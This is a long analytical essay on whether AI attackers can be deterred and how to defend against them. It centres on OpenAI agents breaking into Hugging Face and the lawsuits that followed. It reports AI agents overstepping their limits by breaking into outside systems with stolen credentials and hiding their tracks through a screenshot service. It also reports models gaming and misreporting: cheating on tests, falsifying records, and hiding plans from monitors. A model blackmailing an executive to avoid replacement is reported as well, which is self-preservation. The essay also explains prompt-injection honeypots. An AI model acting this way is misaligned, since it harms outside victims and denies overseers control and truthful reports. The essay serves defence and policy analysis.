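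The technical evidence pointed towards innocent people. The agents used credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and worked from a program belonging to a customer of Modal. In one case described by OpenAI, they sent requests through a public screenshot service. They gave it a web address containing a hidden program, which the service's browser ran, fetching data from Hugging Face and displaying it on the page. The agents then read the data from the screenshot. Hugging Face's logs would have recorded a visit from the screenshot company.

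Hugging Face found out who was responsible because OpenAI told it on 20 July, nine days after the agents got into the production systems. OpenAI told the public the next day. A criminal would have kept quiet, and a less careful company might never have noticed, especially since many of OpenAI's agents shared one credential for the software store, which made it harder to tell from the store's records which agent had done what.

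### A company whose agents break in

A company whose AI agents attack somebody has an address, assets and customers, so it should be much easier to deter than a gang abroad. The legal aftermath of the July intrusion is the first large test of this expectation.

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack to find out whether the company had broken consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). By early August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

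Criminal charges look unlikely under federal law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, as saying he would not bring such a charge under current law. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would make them read like an indictment with a confession attached.

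Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, argues that a company can use ignorance as an excuse only once, and that after several such attacks it knows what its agents can do. OpenAI's own account partly supports this argument. In May, its agents had already found six exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and used them to create a repository on the site. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the Internet without permission. But a criminal court may require proof that the company knew an attack was happening, not just that one might happen again.

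Civil law gives plaintiffs more options. On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST wants a court order against development practices that let agents harm outsiders. A California law in force since January prevents defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm by itself, but LASST still has to prove its case, including its claim that people at OpenAI knew of the unauthorised access or deliberately ignored it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

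California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. The state wants the company to change its practices, give up profits and pay $2,500 for each violation.

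The total fine would depend on what the court counted as a violation. It would be $200,000 for eighty incidents, or $44 million for the 17,600 recovered actions. It could be far more if the court counted every customer the company had misled. A fine at the lower end would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, so the order to change its practices and the loss of profits are probably more serious threats.

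OpenAI says California's lawsuit, filed after the Hugging Face hack, singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. The company says it had already strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Fear of lawsuits may have encouraged those changes, but OpenAI also needed to protect its own systems, which the agents had broken into too.

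Punishing companies could also make it harder to learn about such incidents. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoena with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted documents. METR worried that its report might discourage other AI companies from inviting outside investigators, and says this influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions. A company that expects everything it discloses to become evidence against it may investigate and disclose less. Laws that require companies to report incidents and penalise concealment more heavily than the incident itself would reduce this problem.

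### Do models respond to the chance of being caught?

Nobody ordered the July attack, so threats against would-be hackers could not have prevented it. Threats could have helped only by making OpenAI more careful or, if models respond to them, by influencing the agents directly.

An early experiment suggested that models respond to the risk of being caught. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 act as a trader at an imaginary investment firm. The firm was doing badly, and a colleague passed on a secret tip about a merger. GPT-4 usually traded on the tip, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the real reason from its manager. When the researchers made discovery seem more likely, it traded illegally less often but did not stop.

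Models also seem to misbehave less when they think they are being watched. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gave models a chance to blackmail an executive who was about to replace them. Claude Opus 4 did so 55% of the time when it said the situation was real and 6.5% when it said it was being tested. The researchers did not control which it believed, so something else may explain part of the gap.

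Recent work shows that a threat of punishment can backfire. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models choose office suppliers for a company. A regulation required environmentally certified suppliers, and the cheapest of these cost $2,400 more than an uncertified one. Some prompts also mentioned a fine for the company. The table shows how often six of the models chose a certified supplier.

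| Model | Firm rule, no fine mentioned | Firm rule, unlikely fine of $2,400 | Rule described as optional, likely fine of $7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 79% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 18% |

Mentioning a small fine made several models break a rule they had otherwise obeyed, apparently because they began to treat the fine as a price. People do this too. Okamoto and colleagues cite a study of daycare centres in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. But price alone cannot explain the last column, where Gemini usually chose an uncertified supplier even though a likely fine of $7,200 costs more on average than the $2,400 saved. Being told that the rule was optional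 seems to have influenced its choice more than the money did.

The company would have paid the fine in this experiment. A model can be careful on behalf of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, without fearing anything for itself. Seven of the 12 models became less careful when they learned that the company risked a small fine, and the other five always obeyed the firm rule.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested whether a warning would stop models from cheating. They gave five models 20 programming tasks in which one of the automatic tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass every test only by cheating. Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack, cheated 86% of the time. Half of the prompts warned that a human auditor would review every change to the files, but the warning's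 effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Clear instructions worked much better than the warning. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, no model cheated in 280 attempts. Some of the earlier cheating may have come from uncertainty about what the user wanted, which the threat of an audit didn't resolve. The warning also left out what would happen to a model that cheated.

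*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that actual punishment did no better in a simulated society of AI agents, where most of the agents that received a sanction committed another crime. A language model acts on its prompt, so a sanction that does not change the prompt may not change what the model does. Unlike a person who has been punished, a new copy of a punished agent usually starts with no memory of the punishment.

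### Fear, imitation and training

A model that behaves well because an audit seems likely may be weighing what it could lose, or it may be imitating people in its training text, who usually behave when they expect an audit. If it is weighing losses, a larger stake should deter it more, however the prompt describes that stake. If it is imitating, its behaviour should change with the prompt's wording, and a criminal could remove the deterrent by editing a sentence.

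Imitation explains much of what researchers have seen. Ozer and Nti also asked seven models what they would do in workplace dilemmas. Answering as themselves, the models chose a dishonest or harmful shortcut in 1 of 700 cases. When the prompt told them to assume human impulses, such as stress and a drive for self-preservation, they chose one in 64 of 700. A sentence about being under pressure raised a standard measure of impatience 2.8-fold in a new conversation and 12.6-fold when it followed an earlier answer. These effects look like responses to wording, and Ozer and Nti do not claim that models feel anything.

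Training can also produce behaviour that resembles fear. The agents in the July attack worked hard to satisfy the automatic scorer that they believed would read their records. According to METR, they called agents that had seen their secret code too early "poisoned", and warned newcomers not to look. They falsified parts of roughly 7% of the records METR evaluated, all on a small scale. Yet the fact that the attack was outside their task seldom made them hold back. Their training had rewarded them for good scores, which did not depend on whether they obeyed the law.

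The prospect of being caught cheating on a test led the AIs to commit a more serious offence, breaking into a company. Human criminals sometimes escalate in the same way, for example by attacking a witness to conceal a theft.

Punishment during training carries a similar risk. OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat (Baker and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, 2025). With enough training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans. Anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch cheating would be worse off.

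Companies have long depended on reputation to control employees who could do serious damage. A system administrator can read almost everything, but one who steals may never work in the profession again. An AI agent that takes over the job gets the same access but has no career to protect. Its maker's reputation will suffer if customers hear about a theft, but the agent that committed it may be one of thousands of copies that stop running the same day. Some of the agents at OpenAI risked their own results to gain information for the others.

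### Giving somebody something to lose

Making developers pay for the harm their AI causes can deter them, because they understand the threat and can take precautions. The main weakness, which the economist Steven Shavell described in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), is that nobody can pay more than they own. Suppose a small AI company has $10 million and a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the company expects to pay only $100,000, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on precautions. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could estimate the risk. Liability is also hard to enforce against the maker of a downloadable model, who may be abroad and cannot control what strangers do with it.

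Others want AI agents to carry identification. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching an identifier to each running copy of a system, linked to information such as who is responsible for it and its past incidents. The victim of an accident would know whom to contact, and websites could refuse agents without an identifier. Such a system might have let Hugging Face trace the attack in minutes, except that the July agents used other people's credentials. Other attackers would do the same or pass as human visitors. Identifiers are therefore better for holding honest companies accountable for their mistakes than for catching criminals. They also create a record of what people ask their agents to do, so websites and governments should not be able to look up an agent's owner without good reason.

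In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that governments should give AI agents legal duties and require developers to design agents that refuse to break certain laws, even on their principal's orders. Human subordinates sometimes refuse criminal orders because of conscience or fear of prison. An AI agent may have neither, in which case it would follow such orders unless someone trained it to refuse. This approach does not depend on the agent fearing punishment, and it could work even where the principal is too powerful or too poor to be worth suing.

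Ten of the 12 models that Okamoto and colleagues tested always obeyed a firm rule when there was no pressure to break it. But many of them broke it under pressure from a manager or an employee, and benchmark scores did not predict which models would keep obeying. An agent also has to work out which country's law applies and what an unclear law requires, and some laws are unjust. A criminal can remove law-following training from an open-weight model. Such training is therefore more promising against accidents like the July intrusion, and against people using well-protected commercial models, than against skilled attackers.

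One radical proposal is to give AI systems something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider future AI systems that have their own long-term goals and are powerful enough to threaten people. Today such a system would be property, and its owners could switch it off or change its goals however well it behaved. Salib and Goldstein want to let these systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. The systems could then gain more from years of peaceful trade than from an attack, and they would have something a court could take away.

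The proposal to let AI systems own property applies Becker's argument to a new kind of offender. Like the original, it works only if the offender cares about the future, believes that courts will treat it fairly and cannot escape punishment. A program that can copy itself might keep its money in one copy and commit crimes with another. Property would also give a dangerous system the means to hire people and rent more computers. The proposal does not fit the agents that exist now, either. The ones that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test and expected to stop running soon afterwards, so the right to own property would have given them little to lose.

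## The limits that AI attackers do have

An attacker that punishment doesn't deter still needs computing power, time and a capable model, and still has to avoid being noticed. Defenders could try to rely on these limits instead of human limits. The cost of computing power and the time an attack takes already do little to protect an ordinary company's network. Restricting access to the best models gives defenders a few months, and some kinds of trap may work for much longer.

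### What a long attack costs

AI companies charge by the token, which averages about three-quarters of an English word. An attack uses many tokens because the model retains nothing between steps. At each step, the agent's software sends the model the full record of the work so far, runs the command the model suggests and adds the result to the record. Once the record reaches 50,000 tokens, another 1,000 steps use at least 50 million tokens, although the model writes only a small fraction of them.

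AI companies usually charge much less for text that the model has just processed, so cost estimates that ignore this discount are far too high. Hutchins's figures on MalwareTech for an attempt at The Last Ones match Mythos Preview's undiscounted prices. The AI Security Institute reported much lower costs for other models.

| Model | Cost per million tokens | Cost of a 100-million-token attempt |
|---|---|---|
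| Claude Mythos Preview, as Hutchins estimated | $25 to $125 | $2,500 to $12,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 85 cents | $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46 cents | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 1 cent | $1.19 |

Anthropic's list prices for Mythos Preview were five times those for Opus 4.6, so a similar run would have cost about $425. Since 3 in 10 attempts succeeded, each success would have cost about $1,400. The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, so each success would have cost about $700.

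An AI model was probably already cheaper than a human expert in April, although it looked more expensive at the time. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) put an AI success at $2,900 to $3,500 and an expert's work at $1,750 to $2,625, assuming that the expert would need 14 hours. The Institute now estimates 20 hours, which would cost $2,500 to $3,800 at the same hourly rates. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the harder Zero Energy network was $168, about the price of an hour of the expert's time.

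The cost of a given task is also falling quickly. The Institute compared pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. The cost per task fell from $12.50 with Opus 4.5 to 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, and from $15.17 with Opus 4.6 to $6.12 with GLM-5.2, released four months later. Newer models may also need fewer tokens. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's, even assuming the same price per token.

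### How much success more computing buys

The Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on its shorter hacking tasks by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar pattern on simulated networks, with no sign of a plateau.

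This pattern means that the value of a target determines how much an attacker will spend on computing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $10 attempt has a 20% chance of success and each doubling of the spending adds 5 percentage points. If the target is worth $1,000, those 5 points are worth $50. It is then worth going from $40 to $80 but not from $80 to $160, so the attacker stops at $80, with a 35% chance of success. If computing became 90% cheaper, the attacker would stop at $64, with a 50% chance. For a target worth $1 million, each extra 5 points would be worth $50,000, so cost would hardly restrain the attacker at either price.

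An attacker who will accept any victim may do better with many short attempts than with a few long ones. The Institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. On average, the short attempts use 40 million tokens per success and the long ones about 167 million. But models tend to solve a given task almost always or almost never, so repeating a short attempt on the same target may achieve little. An attacker who wants one particular company's secrets may therefore need the long attempt.

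Very long attacks still cost a lot. The Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that tasks that take a skilled person an hour use millions of tokens, and week-long tasks use billions. At the Opus rate of $850 per billion tokens, a task that needed five billion would cost $4,250, close to the $5,000 for a 40-hour week at the lower of Bowley's hourly rates. If prices keep falling as they did in 2026, this limit may not last more than a year or two.

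Extra computing can't always make up for a lack of ability. Irregular also tests models on real software and hardware without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the hardest challenges in these tests, and only a minority of the medium and hard ones. The Institute found that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. An intruder can find out immediately whether a password works, but may have no way to check whether somebody has noticed the intrusion.

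### Running time and expert hours

In early 2026, agents were slower than experts even at the work they could do. According to the Institute's paper on The Last Ones, quoted in the blog post *Security Jujitsu*, the best Opus 4.6 run completed an estimated 6 hours of expert work in about 10 hours. The 6 hours is the sum of estimates for each step, since nobody had timed an expert. The Institute has since raised its estimate for the whole network from 14 hours to 20. If the estimate for every step rose in proportion, the run completed about 8.6 hours of expert work in 10, which is still slower than an expert.

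Models have probably overtaken experts since then. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. The Institute considers this network significantly harder than The Last Ones, according to Thesis9, so an expert would probably need more than 20 hours. Even 20 hours is two and a half working days, while a model that started at six on Friday evening and took 15.4 hours would finish before half past nine on Saturday morning. The setup error gave the model a head start, so this comparison is somewhat too favourable to it.

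Agents also do well on shorter tasks. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, found that people struggled with a set of hacking challenges even with help from 2025 models, and almost never solved the harder ones. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour with little guidance.

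The time a model needs to choose its next action may protect systems for longer. Hutchins puts the speed of leading models at 30 to 400 tokens a second, so an agent that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each command needs between 2.5 and 33 seconds per decision. Software that cuts off a suspicious machine within one second can therefore act before the agent's next decision, but a member of staff could not. An agent can prepare for this by writing a script that can run hundreds of commands without waiting for the model.

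### Watching and closing accounts

Closed models, which customers can use but not download, run on computers that the developer or its partners control. The company can look for signs of an attack and refuse to keep running the model for the attacker. It can also stop a thousand agents at once by closing the account that runs them, whereas police have to find the members of a criminal gang one by one.

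AI companies have closed attackers' accounts several times. In February 2024, OpenAI worked with Microsoft to shut down accounts linked to five groups that they connected with the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that it had banned a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some of more than $500,000. Over about ten days in September 2025, Anthropic identified and closed the accounts of the suspected Chinese group described earlier.

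In both 2025 cases, the attackers had broken into organisations before they lost their accounts. The suspected Chinese group had told Claude that it worked for a security company doing authorised tests, and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless separately. Genuine testers use many of the same commands as attackers, so a filter strict enough to stop every attack would also stop a lot of legitimate work. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July, when safeguards blocked its own investigation.

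OpenAI tries to reduce this problem by checking who its customers are. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. The public versions have tighter safeguards. Approved security specialists can apply for a version that refuses less, but OpenAI still monitors how they use it. To get that version, an attacker would have to deceive OpenAI or steal an approved customer's account.

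Attackers can also buy access from the illegal resellers mentioned earlier. If the company closes a reseller's account, the reseller can open or steal another, so a ban may only interrupt the attacker briefly and make them pay for new access.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

Open-weight models are a more reliable way round bans, because nobody can monitor or withdraw private copies. Attackers may not need to remove the safeguards, since those on the open models that the Institute tested were weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied after the request was repeated a few times.

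Running a large open model privately requires expensive hardware, which most attackers would have to rent. The rental company could close an attacker's account if it learned of the attack, but it would not normally read the model's conversations. Many companies in different countries also rent out this hardware, whereas only a few develop the best closed models.

Restricting access therefore gives defenders the four to seven months that open models take to catch up in hacking ability. In that time, software makers can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws, though a company that takes a year to install a fix gets no benefit from the lead. Defenders should get this lead again with each new generation of models as long as the gap between open and closed models lasts, but the Institute does not know whether it will.

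### Noisy attackers

The National Cyber Security Centre has found that current attack agents are easy to detect because they search exhaustively. Some attacks have still succeeded. According to Martin, attackers reportedly used Artex, a program that lets AI agents carry out attacks, to compromise the European Commission in October.

The Centre warns that future programs may be designed more for stealth. A developer could make an agent work more slowly, or run only commands that an administrator would use. But an agent that ignores most of what it could explore may miss the one misconfigured server. The Institute's published tests have not yet measured how well models balance stealth against thoroughness, because no defenders were watching.

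### Decoys that talk to the model

Defenders have used honeypots, fake machines planted to catch intruders, for decades. If the intruder is a language model, defenders can now also put instructions in the honeypot's replies. The model reads the replies as text and may follow the instructions, a trick known as prompt injection.

Reworr and Volkov, of the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, used this trick in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) to look for AI agents among ordinary attackers. They put deliberately vulnerable servers on the Internet and hid instructions in the servers' replies. An ordinary attack program ignores such instructions, but a model may obey them. A person could also follow them, so the researchers measured how quickly each response came. MIT Technology Review's *Cyberattacks by AI agents are coming* (2025) reported that Palisade had found eight possible agents and confirmed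 two, out of more than 11 million attempts to access the servers. Those figures are from spring 2025, well before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the National Cyber Security Centre describes.

Defenders can also use prompt injection to stop an attack. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that leads AI agents to fake services. Injected prompts then either send the agent through an endless set of fake folders or get it to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacking machine. Mantis worked more than 95% of the time against the models tested.

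These tricks are unlikely to keep working so well. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models, and build the software around them, to resist prompt injection. They need to do this because the same weakness lets a malicious web page take over an honest customer's agent. Improvements that protect those customers also make attackers' agents harder to trick.

### Decoys that only have to look real

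Newer decoys try to deceive the agent without giving it instructions. *Say Shibboleth* describes AgentSnare, which adds fake files and services during an attack in response to what the agent has done, and AgentTrap, whose fake replies build on one another. A third system, BlackSea, leaves files that run the defender's code on the attacker's computer. This is legally risky, and the computer may belong to someone innocent. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked from a program belonging to a Modal customer, so code like BlackSea's might have run there.

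*Honeyval* (2026) tested fake websites that used a language model to write their replies. The sites fooled most of the attacking agents and kept most of them busy for longer than a decoy with fixed rules did. On average, they also cost less to run than the attack. An agent could reverse this cost advantage by writing a short script that sends thousands of requests, because the decoy needs a separate model call to answer each one. The owner would therefore need to limit how many requests the decoy answers.

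In *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security*, David Bianco of the security research group Cisco Talos argues that a technically convincing decoy may fool an agent when a person would sense something was wrong. He offers no measurements, but the *Honeyval* results are consistent with his view. The Institute's paper, as quoted in *Security Jujitsu*, also observed that a more complex network gave models more chances to get distracted and made it harder for them to keep to their objective.

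### How attackers could adapt

Attackers can tell their agents what decoys look like. One attack agent described in *Say Shibboleth* identified publicly available honeypots 19% of the time without such advice and 97% of the time with it. Suppose a network contains one valuable server and five decoys, and an agent visits them in random order. If it recognises and avoids each decoy 19% of the time, it has a 79% chance of touching at least one before it reaches the server. At 97%, the chance falls to 7%.

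This example assumes that the agent can recognise a decoy without connecting to it. In practice it may need to connect first, which can set off an alarm. Publicly available honeypots are the easiest to recognise because anyone can study their code. A company could make its own decoys look like its real servers. It could also disguise some real servers as decoys so that cautious agents avoid them.

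A fake password is harder to recognise than a fake server, so this kind of trap may keep working as models improve. If the company generates it in the same way as its real passwords and leaves it where a careless employee might, nothing in the password itself shows that it is fake. The attacker has to either use it or ignore a password that might be real. Better models can still look for clues in the surroundings, such as a password that is suspiciously easy to find. OpenAI's agents collected and used many exposed credentials in July, and a planted one could have alerted Hugging Face the first time they tried it.

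Employees have no reason to use a planted password, so a company can let software respond automatically when someone does. For example, the software could disconnect the computer that used it, which would rarely interrupt legitimate work. But a planted password won't stop an agent that never finds it, or one that gets in through a new flaw and needs no password.

Detection can do an attacker lasting harm. Bianco points out that once defenders share details of an attacker's methods, the attacker can't make those methods secret again. AI should make new tools cheaper to build, but he expects people will still have to replace and check most of the servers and accounts that defenders discover.

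Decoys may also help AI companies find accounts to close. *Say Shibboleth* investigates ways to identify the model behind an attack and the software controlling it. A company that recognised a closed model could send the model's developer the times and commands of the attack, for the developer to compare with its own records. If the attacker were running a downloaded model on a private machine, the developer would have no records to compare and no account to close.

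## Cryptography and the small number of human codebreakers

An intruder who gets past every alarm and decoy may still find only encrypted files. Encryption is the usual example of a hard barrier, and tireless guessing is no threat to a random 128-bit key. One machine trying a trillion keys a second would need far longer than the age of the universe. Even a billion such machines, which on average would have to try half the possible keys, would take

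2^127 ÷ 10^21 ≈ 1.7 × 10^17 seconds

or about 5.4 billion years. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so making the key 30 bits longer would cancel out the advantage of having a billion machines instead of one. AI doesn't speed up the guessing, because a simple program can already guess as fast as the hardware allows.

Attackers who know a shortcut don't have to try every key. Public-key ciphers, which let a browser and a website agree on a secret over an open line, require each user to publish a number related to their secret key. With RSA, the oldest cipher of this kind in wide use, that number is the product of two large primes, and anyone who can find the primes has the key. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, rates an 862-bit RSA key as no stronger than a random key of 74 bits, and the billion machines could try every 74-bit key in 19 seconds. Newer public-key ciphers use elliptic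 curves. A key for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, is 256 bits long, but the best general attack listed in cryptography.consulting's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?* takes about 2^128 operations. A better shortcut would lower these figures.

### Trust based on failed attacks

Almost no cipher has a proof that rules out shortcuts for breaking it. One exception combines the message with a random key of the same length that is never reused, which is impractical for nearly everything people do online. Trust in the others comes from experience. As Anthropic (2026) put it in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Westerbaan (2023), in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, described the idea that breaking a cipher takes a minimum amount of computing as a hope, and added that cryptographers had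 sometimes misjudged that amount because they did not know certain tricks.

Failed attacks on a cipher are weak evidence that it is secure if few people have tried to break it. Suppose a cipher has a serious weakness, and codebreakers have a 10% chance of finding it each year. The chance that it goes unnoticed for 20 years is about 12%. If so few people study the cipher that the yearly chance of finding the weakness is only 2%, the chance that it goes unnoticed for 20 years rises to about 67%. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that encryption depends on volunteers and underfunded labs, so this low level of scrutiny may be common for less famous ciphers.

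One such cipher, HAWK, failed in July 2026. It was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. According to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum, it had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview found and verified an attack in about 60 hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack cut the estimated work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The estimated work fell even more for the larger versions, but they remained impractical to attack. HAWK's designers, who had known about the attack since June, withdrew HAWK 17 hours after Anthropic made the attack public.

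In the same project, the model improved an attack on a seven-round version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data once both sides have a key. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles the data in ten rounds, and codebreakers estimate its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), the model was reluctant at first and the researchers had to encourage it. It then took three days and a billion tokens to refine the attack into its published form.

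*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that neither result affected any system in use, but it puts the cost of each at about $100,000. For the price of one fighter jet, a government could therefore study hundreds of ciphers without having to find hundreds of cryptographers.

### A new factoring record

RSA challenge numbers are products of two large primes, published so that people could test how hard they are to factor. Gudipati (2026) records in *50286...78379 (130-digits)* that Eric Lu factored RSA-260, which has 260 digits (862 bits), on 3 September 2026. The previous record, a 250-digit number, had stood since February 2020.

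RSA-260 remained unfactored even though free factoring programs were already available. Stamm-Wilbrandt used one to factor a 100-digit challenge number on a home computer in under eight minutes, so a lack of software was probably not the main obstacle. Factoring a number as long as RSA-260 also takes a great deal of computing, and probably the time of someone who knows how to run such a large calculation. AI agents could supply that expertise, but an attacker would still have to pay for the computing.

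The computing needed to factor a key rises steeply with the key's length. By the usual approximate formula for the best known factoring method, a 1,024-bit key takes about 80 times as much work as the 862-bit number. A 2,048-bit key, the common size today, takes about 90 billion times as much work as that number, and better programming will not make up a difference that large.

### A new attack on lattices

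Large quantum computers, if anyone manages to build them, could break RSA and elliptic curves. Governments therefore want everyone to switch to post-quantum ciphers, which should resist such attacks. The main US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and an attacker has to find the grid point closest to a given position. The standards use structured lattices, whose repeating pattern makes keys smaller and calculations faster but might also give attackers a weakness to exploit.

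On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that does exploit it. For certain structured problems, its running time grows far more slowly with lattice size than experts had believed possible. A panel of cryptographers had two weeks to examine the work before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack does not threaten the standards at present, because it takes vastly more computing than older attacks that are themselves far out of reach. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the smallest versions of the standards.

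This is because the algorithm's advantage appears only as each structured part of the lattice grows, while ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep those parts at a fixed size and become stronger by adding more of them. Still, the panel expects the attack to improve. It recommends that each application use the highest security level it can support, and wants standards bodies to approve ciphers based on other kinds of mathematics, even if those ciphers are less efficient.

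The same work also produced evidence that some ciphers are safe. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that three of Anthropic's four papers support the security of lattice cryptography. Anthropic also found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice cipher, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. It asks AI companies to publish what they tried, what resisted and how much effort they spent, because a strong model's failed attack can support trust in a cipher, as failed attacks by people always have.

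### Proofs that a computer can check

For some claims, a proof can replace a history of failed attacks as evidence. Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that cryptographers can often prove that anyone who broke a scheme efficiently could also solve a particular mathematical problem efficiently. Anthropic wrote its lattice proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so readers don't have to trust the model that found the proofs or wait for one of a few experts to have time to check them.

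Machine-checked proofs would help most with mistakes in how designers use a hard problem. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents generate large numbers of possible attacks on published designs. Almost all failed exact tests, but those that passed showed that eight designs did not do what their designers had promised. One was a voting system that failed to let people under pressure hide how they had voted. In every case the underlying problem was as hard as before, and the mistake was in what the designers had built on it.

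A proof could have caught such mistakes if it used the right definition of security. For example, a flawless proof that strangers cannot read a vote would not protect a voter whose employer demands to see it. Hurst points out that nobody yet knows how hard the underlying problem is. Users still rely on the fact that everyone who has tried to solve it has failed.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

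In October 2026, AI models disproved the exponential time hypothesis, one of the best-known assumptions about hard problems. One such problem, 3-SAT, asks whether any set of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. With *n* choices there are 2^*n* combinations. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that the worst cases of such problems take exponential time, so that adding a fixed number of choices always doubles the work. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it separately. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. An internal Claude model discovered the method, and Lean has checked the proof.

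This does not in itself break any cipher in use. The hypothesis was about the worst cases of a problem as it grows without limit, whereas a cipher has a fixed size and needs its randomly chosen keys to be hard to find. A cipher can also stay secure against an attack that takes less than exponential time. The best factoring method has taken less than exponential time for decades, and RSA's users have coped by choosing longer keys.

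The refutation has nevertheless given codebreakers new ideas. Akshima, Kiltz and colleagues at Bochum used it to attack elliptic curves, as kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, reports. For a curve of *b* bits, their method takes about

2^(*C* × *b* / (log *b*)^(1/4))

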